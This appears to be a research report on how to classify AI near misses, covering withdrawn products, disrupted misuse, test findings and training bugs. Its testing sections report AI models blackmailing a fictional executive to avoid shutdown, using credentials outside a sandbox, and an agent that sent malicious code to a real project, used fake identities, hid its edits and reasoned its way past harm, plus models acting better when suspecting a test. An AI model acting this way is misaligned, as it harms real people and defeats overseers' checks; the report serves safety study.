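On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a real place and type what they wanted to see there. Google's launch announcement, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026), suggests uses such as reconstructing Pompeii or planning a lakeside cabin, and states that the tool was available worldwide that day. Google withdrew the tool the next day.

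In between, people had used it to fake satellite pictures. Journalists at the news agency AFP generated images of an explosion in Paris, a nuclear site in Iran and a bomb crater in Russia (*‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*, AFP in The Straits Times, 2026). GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies images of conflicts, reported that people were already inventing military positions and relabelling buildings as schools. Google conceded in a statement that users had shared screenshots that seemed to break its rules (reproduced in Schenck, *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, 2026). The company pointed out that the images carried watermarks and never appeared in the main version of Google Earth. But the watermarks were invisible, so they would not have warned someone who saw a screenshot on social media.

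The OECD's monitor classifies this as an AI incident. OECD's *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026) says that harm had occurred because the images had circulated and violated policies. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. The explanation is unconvincing because breaking a company's rules is not a harm in itself, and some of the pictures circulated because critics were demonstrating the danger. One user quoted in Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) claimed "immediate, catastrophic damage to the credibility of satellite imagery", but nobody seems to have measured any loss of trust. Harm was plausible, since an AI picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled financial markets in 2023. Unless someone shows that one of the Google Earth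 images deceived people and harmed them as a result, "near miss" is the better label.

Three weeks earlier, Meta had withdrawn an AI image feature. From Tuesday 7 July, users of its AI chatbot could name any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into a generated picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that Meta did not notify the people depicted. Privacy advocates and a Hollywood union objected, and Meta discontinued the feature that Friday. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, quotes the company's explanation that it had "missed the mark".

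The argument for an AI incident is stronger here. If using someone's likeness without consent violates their rights, the harm is complete as soon as the picture exists, and neither luck nor a safeguard can prevent it afterwards. OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) labels the case an incident on these grounds, although the entry does not identify which law Meta broke. The entry is dated 8 July, two days before the withdrawal, so the classification did not depend on Meta's decision to withdraw.

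### When the reason is not safety

In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) treats the retirement as a response to harm, because OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OpenAI gave a commercial reason in its announcement, that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

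Both reasons may have played a part, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered, but the classification does not depend on the answer. The suicides and crises were AI incidents if the allegations in the lawsuits are true, and retiring the model does not change whether they are true. The monitor's explanation mistakenly states as fact that the model "directly contributed" to the harms, which the lawsuits only allege.

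### How recalls deal with the same problem

American regulators of medical devices and cars have long separated the fault in a product from what the maker does about it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each recall of a medical device into one of three classes:

- Class I, if there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause death or serious harm to health.
- Class II, if it may cause temporary or reversible harm, or if the probability of serious harm is remote.
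- Class III, if it is unlikely to cause any harm to health.

The FDA's assessors consider whether the device has already injured anyone, but a recall can be Class I without any injuries. The agency does not count some withdrawals as recalls. A "market withdrawal" involves a minor violation or none, as when a company rotates its stock. A "stock recovery" involves products that have not left the company's control. By analogy, retiring a chatbot because few people use it would be a market withdrawal, and Microsoft's postponement would resemble a stock recovery.

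Car recalls are more useful as a model for the record itself. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration what the defect is, how many vehicles may have it, how it discovered the defect and how it will fix it. In December 2025 the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them drive past a stopped school bus while its red lights were flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such events that school year, five of them after Waymo had reported changes to the software. Nobody was injured. Waymo delivered the remedy as a software update, and recalls of this kind need not take cars off the road.

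In this report's terms, the Waymo case consists of one hazard, at least 19 hazardous events and one response. Each event was a near miss if a child could plausibly have been crossing. Someone who counted only the recall would record one event instead of at least 19, and would not learn that the first attempted fix had apparently failed.

### What a record would need

A useful record of an AI withdrawal would include how many people were exposed and for how long, what complaints the company had received, and why it acted. The table shows how much of this is public for three of the cases.

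| | GPT-4o update | Google Earth images | Meta's Instagram feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Three to five days for most users | About a day | Three days |
| People exposed | Unknown; ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users | Unknown; anyone who saw the pictures | Unknown; any adult with a public account |
| Known complaints | Flattery; encouragement to stop medical treatment | Faked military sites; loss of trust in satellite images | Use of people's faces without consent or notice |
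| Company's stated reason | Behaviour fell short of expectations | Apparent breaches of its policies | Critical feedback |
| Harm by the time of withdrawal | Unknown | Disputed | Yes, if the loss of control over one's likeness counts |

The number of people exposed is missing in every case, so outsiders can't turn the complaints into a rate. The companies should be able to make good estimates from their logs of how many people used each product. For Meta and Google Earth, though, the users were not the main people at risk. A record of the Meta case would need the number of people depicted, and Google cannot easily count everyone who saw a screenshot.

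People can also remain exposed to a product's output after the product is withdrawn. Rolling back GPT-4o stopped the flattery, but withdrawing an image generator does not delete the pictures it has already made. A fake picture of a missile site created on 30 July could still mislead someone in December. The record should therefore give the date of the withdrawal and state whether the product's output is still in circulation.

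### Whether a record discourages withdrawals

Companies may hesitate to withdraw a product if doing so puts them on a public list of failures, and delays matter. Google removed its tool within a day, but a company more worried about its record might have left it running while working on better guardrails.

The worry is a good argument against counting withdrawals, but a weaker one against recording the events behind them. Suppose two companies release the same flawed chatbot, each with a million daily users. One withdraws it after four days, and the other leaves it up and quietly fixes it after 60. A list of withdrawals includes only the first company. A record of exposure shows 4 million user-days for the first and 60 million for the second, which gives companies a reason to act quickly. Quiet fixes are plausible. OpenAI's change to the system prompt eased much of the problem before the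 rollback began, and if it had worked completely, the public might never have heard about the update's faults.

Legal liability is harder to deal with. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove that the maker was negligent or the product defective. The rule exists partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. But many courts do not extend it to a company's written analysis of what went wrong, which is what others could learn from. OpenAI published a long account of its mistakes, while Meta's explanation was three sentences long. Without some protection for candid accounts, companies have good reason to say as little as Meta did.

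## How should misuse that a developer stopped be classified?

An attempt to misuse an AI system is a near miss if it could plausibly have hurt somebody and did not. A developer who stops an attempt can see what the person asked for and what the model replied, but seldom what the person did next. A company that announces it has "disrupted" an operation may have stepped in before anyone used the model's output, partway through the operation, or after months of successful fraud.

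### What the companies count

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish reports on misuse, but they count different things. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, instead consists of case studies of operations, some of which involved many accounts.

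OpenAI also reports mainly by operation. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two "clusters" of ChatGPT accounts without giving the number of accounts in either. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced bans on two more clusters in October, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI counts referrals to law enforcement separately. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports over 200 from July to September 2026, a number OpenAI did not break down.

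The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is organised by attack technique and draws on both Google's work for hacked organisations and misuse of its own model, Gemini. In July, Microsoft described a way of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi that also appears in Anthropic's account of a Russian espionage operation. Someone adding up the companies' reports could count that operation twice.

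The number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of people behind them. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to copy the model behind ChatGPT. By contrast, one Anthropic account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The OECD's monitor covers all 832 of Anthropic's banned accounts in one entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026).

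### Four outcomes

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot to write emails that appear to come from a bank. The developer might stop the fraud at four stages.

| Outcome | What happens | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Refused request | The model declines to write the emails | Usually just a working safeguard |
| Account banned before any use of the output | The model writes the emails, but the fraudster loses the account and never sends them | Near miss, if the fraudster could have sent them |
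| Operation disrupted midway | The fraudster has sent 1,000 emails when the ban comes | Near miss if nobody has lost money; otherwise an AI incident, perhaps with near misses alongside it |
| Misuse found after harm | Forty people have already paid | AI incident |

A refusal rarely needs more than an automatic count, much like a cash machine's rejection of a wrong PIN. A refusal needs a full record only when another safeguard had already failed or the person clearly had the means to continue.

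A model can refuse one request without disrupting the rest of an operation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, which evidently did not depend on its help with that plan.

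Developers can rarely confirm that a banned user's output went unused or that the ban ended the danger, so it is hard to be sure that a ban was a near miss, even when it seems to have come before any use of the output. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user whose account its misuse scans had flagged, and did not tell the police. Canadian police allege that the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Whether or not ChatGPT contributed to the attack, the ban had only removed the user's access to a chatbot.

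*From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) describes a fake dating service that used ChatGPT for its advertising and, by OpenAI's estimate, probably defrauded hundreds of men a month. This is an AI incident, not a near miss, even though banning the accounts may have spared later victims.

Some misuse is carried out in full and still has little or no effect. The two Chinese clusters in OpenAI's June report posted comments and cartoons about data centres and tariffs, and most of the posts that OpenAI found got little or no response. The bans came after the posts, so they can't explain the lack of harm. The Iranian operation in October got further, placing almost 100 articles under false names. Whether that counts as harm depends on the definition. The closest category on the OECD's list is harm to "communities", and nobody has shown whether the articles caused any such harm, or how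 much.

### When one operation has several outcomes

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The campaign was an AI incident for the organisations that lost data and at most a near miss for the others. A database that allows only one label per operation must classify the whole campaign as an AI incident, and so cannot record the failed attempts separately.

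Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a similar operation in more detail. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic describes three break-ins:

- At an education technology company, they took a large amount of students' personal data.
- At a government agency in Southeast Asia, they retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses.
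- At a retailer, they reached the live systems and showed that they could change them, but Anthropic mentions no theft or damage.

The first two are AI incidents if loss of control over personal data counts as harm. The retailer may have had a serious near miss, since the attackers had got past its defences and apparently chose not to do anything. It would be wrong to record the attempts on the other 47 or so organisations as near misses too, because "targeted" can mean anything from a week spent trying to get in to a single automated scan of a website. An attempt should count only if it got far enough to make a break-in plausible.

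In 2026, Google discovered a plot at an earlier stage. Criminals had found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool, almost certainly with the help of AI, and planned to exploit it on a large scale. Google told the tool's maker, which has since fixed the flaw. The Google Threat Intelligence Group claims only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. That caution seems right. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals had also made mistakes that probably interfered with the exploit. The event looks like a near miss, but what stopped the harm should be recorded as "unknown".

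Google does not think the criminals used Gemini. If Google is right, it intervened in the misuse of another developer's model, and that developer may have seen nothing worth reporting.

### Intent, skill and what the model added

Judging whether harm was plausible usually means asking what could have happened if chance details had been different, such as whether another car was at the junction. In deliberate misuse, whether harm follows depends much more on the person's choices. They can try again after failing, or they may have typed a threat in anger without ever meaning it.

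A Florida case shows how hard it is to establish intent and means. In March 2026 a man told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI and police arrested him (The Asia Business Daily, *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*). He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). Harm was still plausible, because he had described where he would wait for her and could presumably have bought a gun.

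It is less clear that this was an AI near miss. The man seems to have confided in ChatGPT without getting much help from it, and he would have been just as dangerous if he had kept a diary instead. On that reading, the AI system was part of the safeguard, not the hazard. The OECD's monitor nevertheless includes a similar case, *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), in which a father had discussed harming his eight-year-old son.

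Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm someone can do with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. In one of its cases, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards kept this work off its stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given limited, mostly clerical help. It does not assert that the researcher meant harm. The research may have been hazardous anyway, since laboratory accidents can happen without bad intent, but Claude probably added little to the hazard, so calling this an AI near miss would overstate what the model did.

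### When the harm moves to another provider

A person who loses access to one model can often find another. Anthropic found that the developer of a platform giving virologists in unsupported regions access to Claude had set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models for different parts of their work.

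Some made-up numbers show what this does to the value of a ban. Suppose a fraudster with a good model has a 30 per cent chance of cheating somebody. After a ban, there is an 80 per cent chance that the fraudster switches to a slightly worse model, which offers a 25 per cent chance of success. Otherwise the fraudster carries on without AI and succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The probability of fraud after the ban is

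0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.21.

The ban lowered the risk from 30 to 21 per cent, so it averted less than a third of the expected harm. Most of the remaining risk moved to another company, where the first developer can't see it.

If the fraudster then cheats someone with the second model, the result is an AI incident, regardless of what the first developer recorded. So "outcome unknown" is a better entry than "near miss" when the person is still free to continue and nobody has followed up. An arrest, or a repair to the flaw that the attackers planned to use, is much stronger evidence of averted harm than a ban.

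Displacement can still do some good. The bird flu researcher ended up with models that were less useful for the work, and a fraudster who has to open new accounts every week has less time for fraud.

### What the published cases leave out

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Its set of 832 banned accounts includes only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. So neither collection can show what share of all misuse ends without harm.

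The published record omits misuse that nobody detected. Some misuse is hard to detect because each request looks innocent on its own. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asked about prices and suppliers while buying parts for the Russian defence industry. Other misuse comes to light only because an outsider notices it. According to *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. The misuse most likely to escape detection may also be the most successful, which would make the published record understate the danger.

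A rise in bans can come from better detection. If a developer has 10,000 malicious accounts and catches 20 per cent of them, it bans 2,000. If it has 8,000 the next year and catches 40 per cent, it bans 3,200. Bans have risen by 60 per cent while misuse has fallen by a fifth. The number of police referrals similarly depends on where the company sets its threshold. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes the test as an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others and calls its criteria flexible. A small change in how reviewers read those words could double the number of referrals even if users were no more dangerous than before.

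### Events and incidents in cybersecurity

Security teams have long had to separate a few serious attacks from many failed ones. NIST's 2012 guide to handling computer security incidents defines an "event" as any observable occurrence in a system or network, and an "incident" as a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of security policies, acceptable use policies or standard security practices. The international vocabulary ISO/IEC 27000 instead defines an incident as unwanted events with a significant probability of compromising an organisation's operations and threatening its information security.

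Neither the ISO/IEC nor the NIST definition of a security incident requires harm. If a bank expels an intruder before anything is stolen, the intrusion is still a security incident, whereas an AI case with the same outcome would be a near miss. Most refused requests would be events rather than incidents under the ISO/IEC definition, but all of them could be incidents under NIST's wording, read literally, because asking a chatbot for help with fraud breaks its acceptable use policy.

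The standards also assume a different victim. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, explain that security reports usually concern an attacker who exploits a system and harms its operator, while safety reports concern harm the system might do to outsiders. Someone who misuses a chatbot through an ordinary account has not broken into the developer's computers, and the victim is usually a third party. A break-in at a retailer carried out with a chatbot's help can therefore be a security incident for the retailer and a breach of the usage policy for the AI developer, and each may be unaware of the other's record.

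The two-step procedure is still worth borrowing. A developer can log every detected attempt as an event, then classify an event as a near miss if the model gave usable help, the person had the intent and means to cause harm, and there is some evidence that nobody was hurt.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends a similar separation. The forum wants mandatory reports only for events above a clear threshold and prefers voluntary channels for near misses and precursors. It warns that broad definitions would make useful reports harder to find. The forum's members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, would have to write the mandatory reports, so they have an interest in a narrow rule, although near-miss reporting is usually voluntary in other industries too.

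Voluntary sharing would work better if companies could update their entries later. "Banned, outcome unknown" would have been an accurate entry for the Canadian account in June 2025, but it would have needed changing by February 2026.

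## Is dangerous behaviour found in testing a near miss?

Developers and government institutes look for dangerous behaviour by putting AI models in situations that invite it. If a model tries to blackmail somebody in a simulated office, the result could count as evidence of a hazard, because nobody was in danger. It could also count as a near miss if the developer would have released the model without the test, because the test may have been all that protected the public.

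To choose between them, it helps to ask what was exposed during the test and what would have happened without the finding. Suppose the hospital in the dosing example tests its assistant on invented patients, and the assistant orders a tenfold overdose. Nobody was exposed, but without the finding, the hospital would have switched the assistant on the next morning, and the next overdose might have gone to a real patient.

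Exposure is the better basis for a label. The test used an invented patient by design, so bad luck could not have turned that order into an injury. Counting test results as near misses would also penalise developers for testing, just as counting every blocked request penalises those with more filters.

What would have happened without the finding still matters because it shows how urgent the finding is. A flaw that turns up in a routine test a year before release is less alarming than one that somebody finds on the last day, with a test they nearly skipped. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns may be the best real candidate for a near miss of this kind. Even if OpenAI had released it, harm would have occurred only if a user had triggered the behaviour and any remaining safeguards had failed. Someone recording the finding can include the planned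 release date without calling the finding a near miss.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

The best-known simulated case comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. In one experiment, a model controlled an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

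The executive did not exist, so nobody was exposed to harm. The experiments did not stop a release either, since people were already using these models. Anthropic had disclosed similar behaviour by Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025. The finding is therefore evidence of a hazard on either view.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The emails put a threat to the model next to information it could use for blackmail, and the researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to reach its goal. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this, and they knew of no such case in real use. The objection is a good reason not to treat 96 per cent as a forecast, but rare situations can still matter when many people use a model. If 50 million assistants read office email and one in a million encountered a similar situation each year, there would be 50 such situations a year and,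 at the measured rate, 48 blackmail attempts.

One result suggests that the models were not just playing along with a scenario they recognised as fictional. When researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If it had been playing along, it should have used blackmail more often when it stated that it was being tested, although a model's statements do not prove what drives its behaviour.

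A real event has since made the scenario look less far-fetched. An Anthropic post about its simulations in summer 2026 describes an autonomous agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. The attack is an AI incident if damage to someone's reputation counts as harm.

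### Credentials from outside a sandbox

Anthropic has tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a model can reach. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. The figure was 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

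These percentages measure the strength of a tendency, not the number of near misses. The classification of a single run depends on what the credentials give access to. If the tester planted a password that works only on a dummy server, the run is evidence of a hazard. If the agent finds and uses a password to a company's live systems, the run is a hazardous event, even though it happened during a test.

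### The July 2026 attack on a software project

In July 2026, Mythos 5 acted against real people during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' filters against hacking and gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools. In ten runs, nine of them with Mythos 5, the agent went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet.

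In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run harmful code.

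The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its systems and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor on the exercise itself.

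*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) concludes that no real-world harm resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) says the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both can be true, because someone who wastes an evening arguing with fake contributors has been affected, but not in a way that clearly fits the OECD's list of harms.

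The submission was a hazardous event as well as a test result, because the maintainer and the project's users were real, just as they would have been if the agent had been working for a paying customer. It was also a near miss, because a less careful maintainer could have let the malicious code into software that people install. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The people who refused or isolated the code had no part in its test, so AISI was largely lucky that they were careful.

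AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. These conditions make it hard to estimate how often the same thing would happen elsewhere, but the maintainer in this case was a real person.

A definition that depends on whether a test stopped a release would exclude this event, because Anthropic had already deployed Mythos 5 in June. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that invited partners could use the model without the safety classifiers of its public counterpart.

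AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour before its release, this time entirely in simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model created fake identities and used them to deceive simulated developers. The behaviour was much the same as in July, but nobody outside the test could have been hurt, so the finding is evidence of a hazard rather than a near miss.

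### What the replays showed

AISI also replayed the attack without internet access, using a simulator to produce the responses the agent would have received. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started the replay just before the agent submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from that. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

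With about four of the additions in place, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for believing they were not. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning".

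The replays show that the agent was almost certain to continue the attack from that starting point, but not how often an agent would reach that point. To find out whether the problem was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

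| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
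| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros have different implications. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack an easier target. Opus 5.5's main reason was that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, which is more reassuring unless the model behaved well because it detected signs of a test.

### When a model suspects a test

The newer Claude models in the table attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues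 do not think their results can settle the question.

The same doubt applies to the low sandbox figure for Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of that model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 30 per cent when it does not. If it suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, testers will measure a rate of

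0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.30 ≈ 0.022,

or about 2 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 1 per cent of real tasks, the rate in use will be almost 30 per cent, about 14 times as high.

Testers could look only at runs in which the model voiced no suspicion of being tested, but that would leave just 12 of 300. If the model misbehaved in four of those, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be 10 to 65 per cent. The model might also have suspected a test without writing it down.

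A model that recognises that its targets are simulated may also look more dangerous than it is, because it may attack them when it would have left real people alone. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 per cent in the table may overstate the danger. But models also mistake real situations for simulations. In July, Mythos 5 treated real people as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model states that nothing is real.

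All this affects how well a test predicts behaviour in use, but not how to classify the July attack, because the maintainer was exposed regardless of what the model took him or her to be.

### Deception under California law

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The other covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes this clause, which excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behaviour". Developers normally have 15 days to report, and New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

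The exclusion makes sense for simulated tests because it avoids penalising developers who look for deception. It probably doesn't apply to the July attack, because AISI designed that exercise to measure hacking ability. But the clause probably doesn't cover the attack either, because the agent deceived a software maintainer, not Anthropic, and nobody has shown that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

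The exclusion also depends on a test's purpose rather than on who was exposed. Suppose a developer runs a test designed to elicit deception, and the model gets past its monitoring and onto the live internet. Read literally, the law might exclude that event, even though real people could have been hurt.

### Sorting findings by exposure

A better rule is to classify each test run by what the model could reach and what it did.

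| What happened in the test | Classification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaved dangerously, but could reach only simulated people and systems | Evidence of a hazard | The blackmail experiments; GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks |
| A model with dangerous abilities could reach real people or systems, but stayed within its task | Hazardous situation | The other 112 runs of AISI's exercise |
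| The model acted dangerously towards real people or systems, and nobody was harmed | Hazardous event, and a near miss if harm was plausible | The malicious code in July |
| The model's actions harmed someone | AI incident | An agent deletes a real company's data during a test |

If the public is already using the model, the record should mention that separately. A simulated attack is still only evidence of a hazard, but users may be exposed to it, and the developer can't protect them just by delaying a release.

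Testers should check exposure in the logs, because a test can reach real systems without their intending it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Classifying that run from the test plan alone would have meant recording it as a simulation.

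## When does a mistake in training or release preparation count?

Engineers can make dangerous mistakes before anyone uses their model, such as reversing a sign in the formula that scores its answers, letting test questions leak into the training data, or preparing the wrong checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for release. If someone catches the mistake before the model reaches users, it belongs in a safety record only if it could plausibly have led to harm; otherwise it is an ordinary bug.

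### Telling a hazard from a bug

Suppose the company behind the hospital's dosing assistant makes three mistakes in one week:

- A typing error crashes a training run.
- An engineer schedules an old checkpoint, which still has the conversion flaw, for installation in 50 hospitals. A colleague notices the day before.
- Questions from the company's dosing test end up in the training data. The new model scores 98 per cent, when it would have scored 85 per cent on questions it had never seen.

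The company can sort these mistakes by asking what would have happened if nobody had noticed them. The crash would have harmed no one, because it left no model to install. The old checkpoint would have calculated tenfold overdoses for real patients. The leaked questions don't make the assistant worse at calculating doses, but the company can no longer tell from the test how accurate it is.

The old checkpoint is a hazard before its installation begins, since no patient is exposed to it. If an engineer halts the installation partway through, before any ward uses the software, the event is a near miss, because something that could cause harm was already under way. The OECD would call both cases AI hazards.

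"Release" has to include a developer's internal use of a model. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company used its model Claude Mythos Preview widely for its own research, model training and security work before any customer had access. A mistake that a developer catches just before a public launch may already have affected the developer's own systems for weeks.

### OpenAI's reversed reward

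An early OpenAI experiment trained a small language model on people's ratings of its writing. In one task, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the model had to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Training was supposed to maximise

rating − β × drift,

where "rating" is a prediction of how much people would like the text, "drift" measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and β sets how much drift matters.

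While reorganising the code, someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty. In effect, the model maximised

−rating − β × drift,

so it wrote fluent text of the kind people rated worst. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening.

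The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, could have allowed a rater to stop the training.

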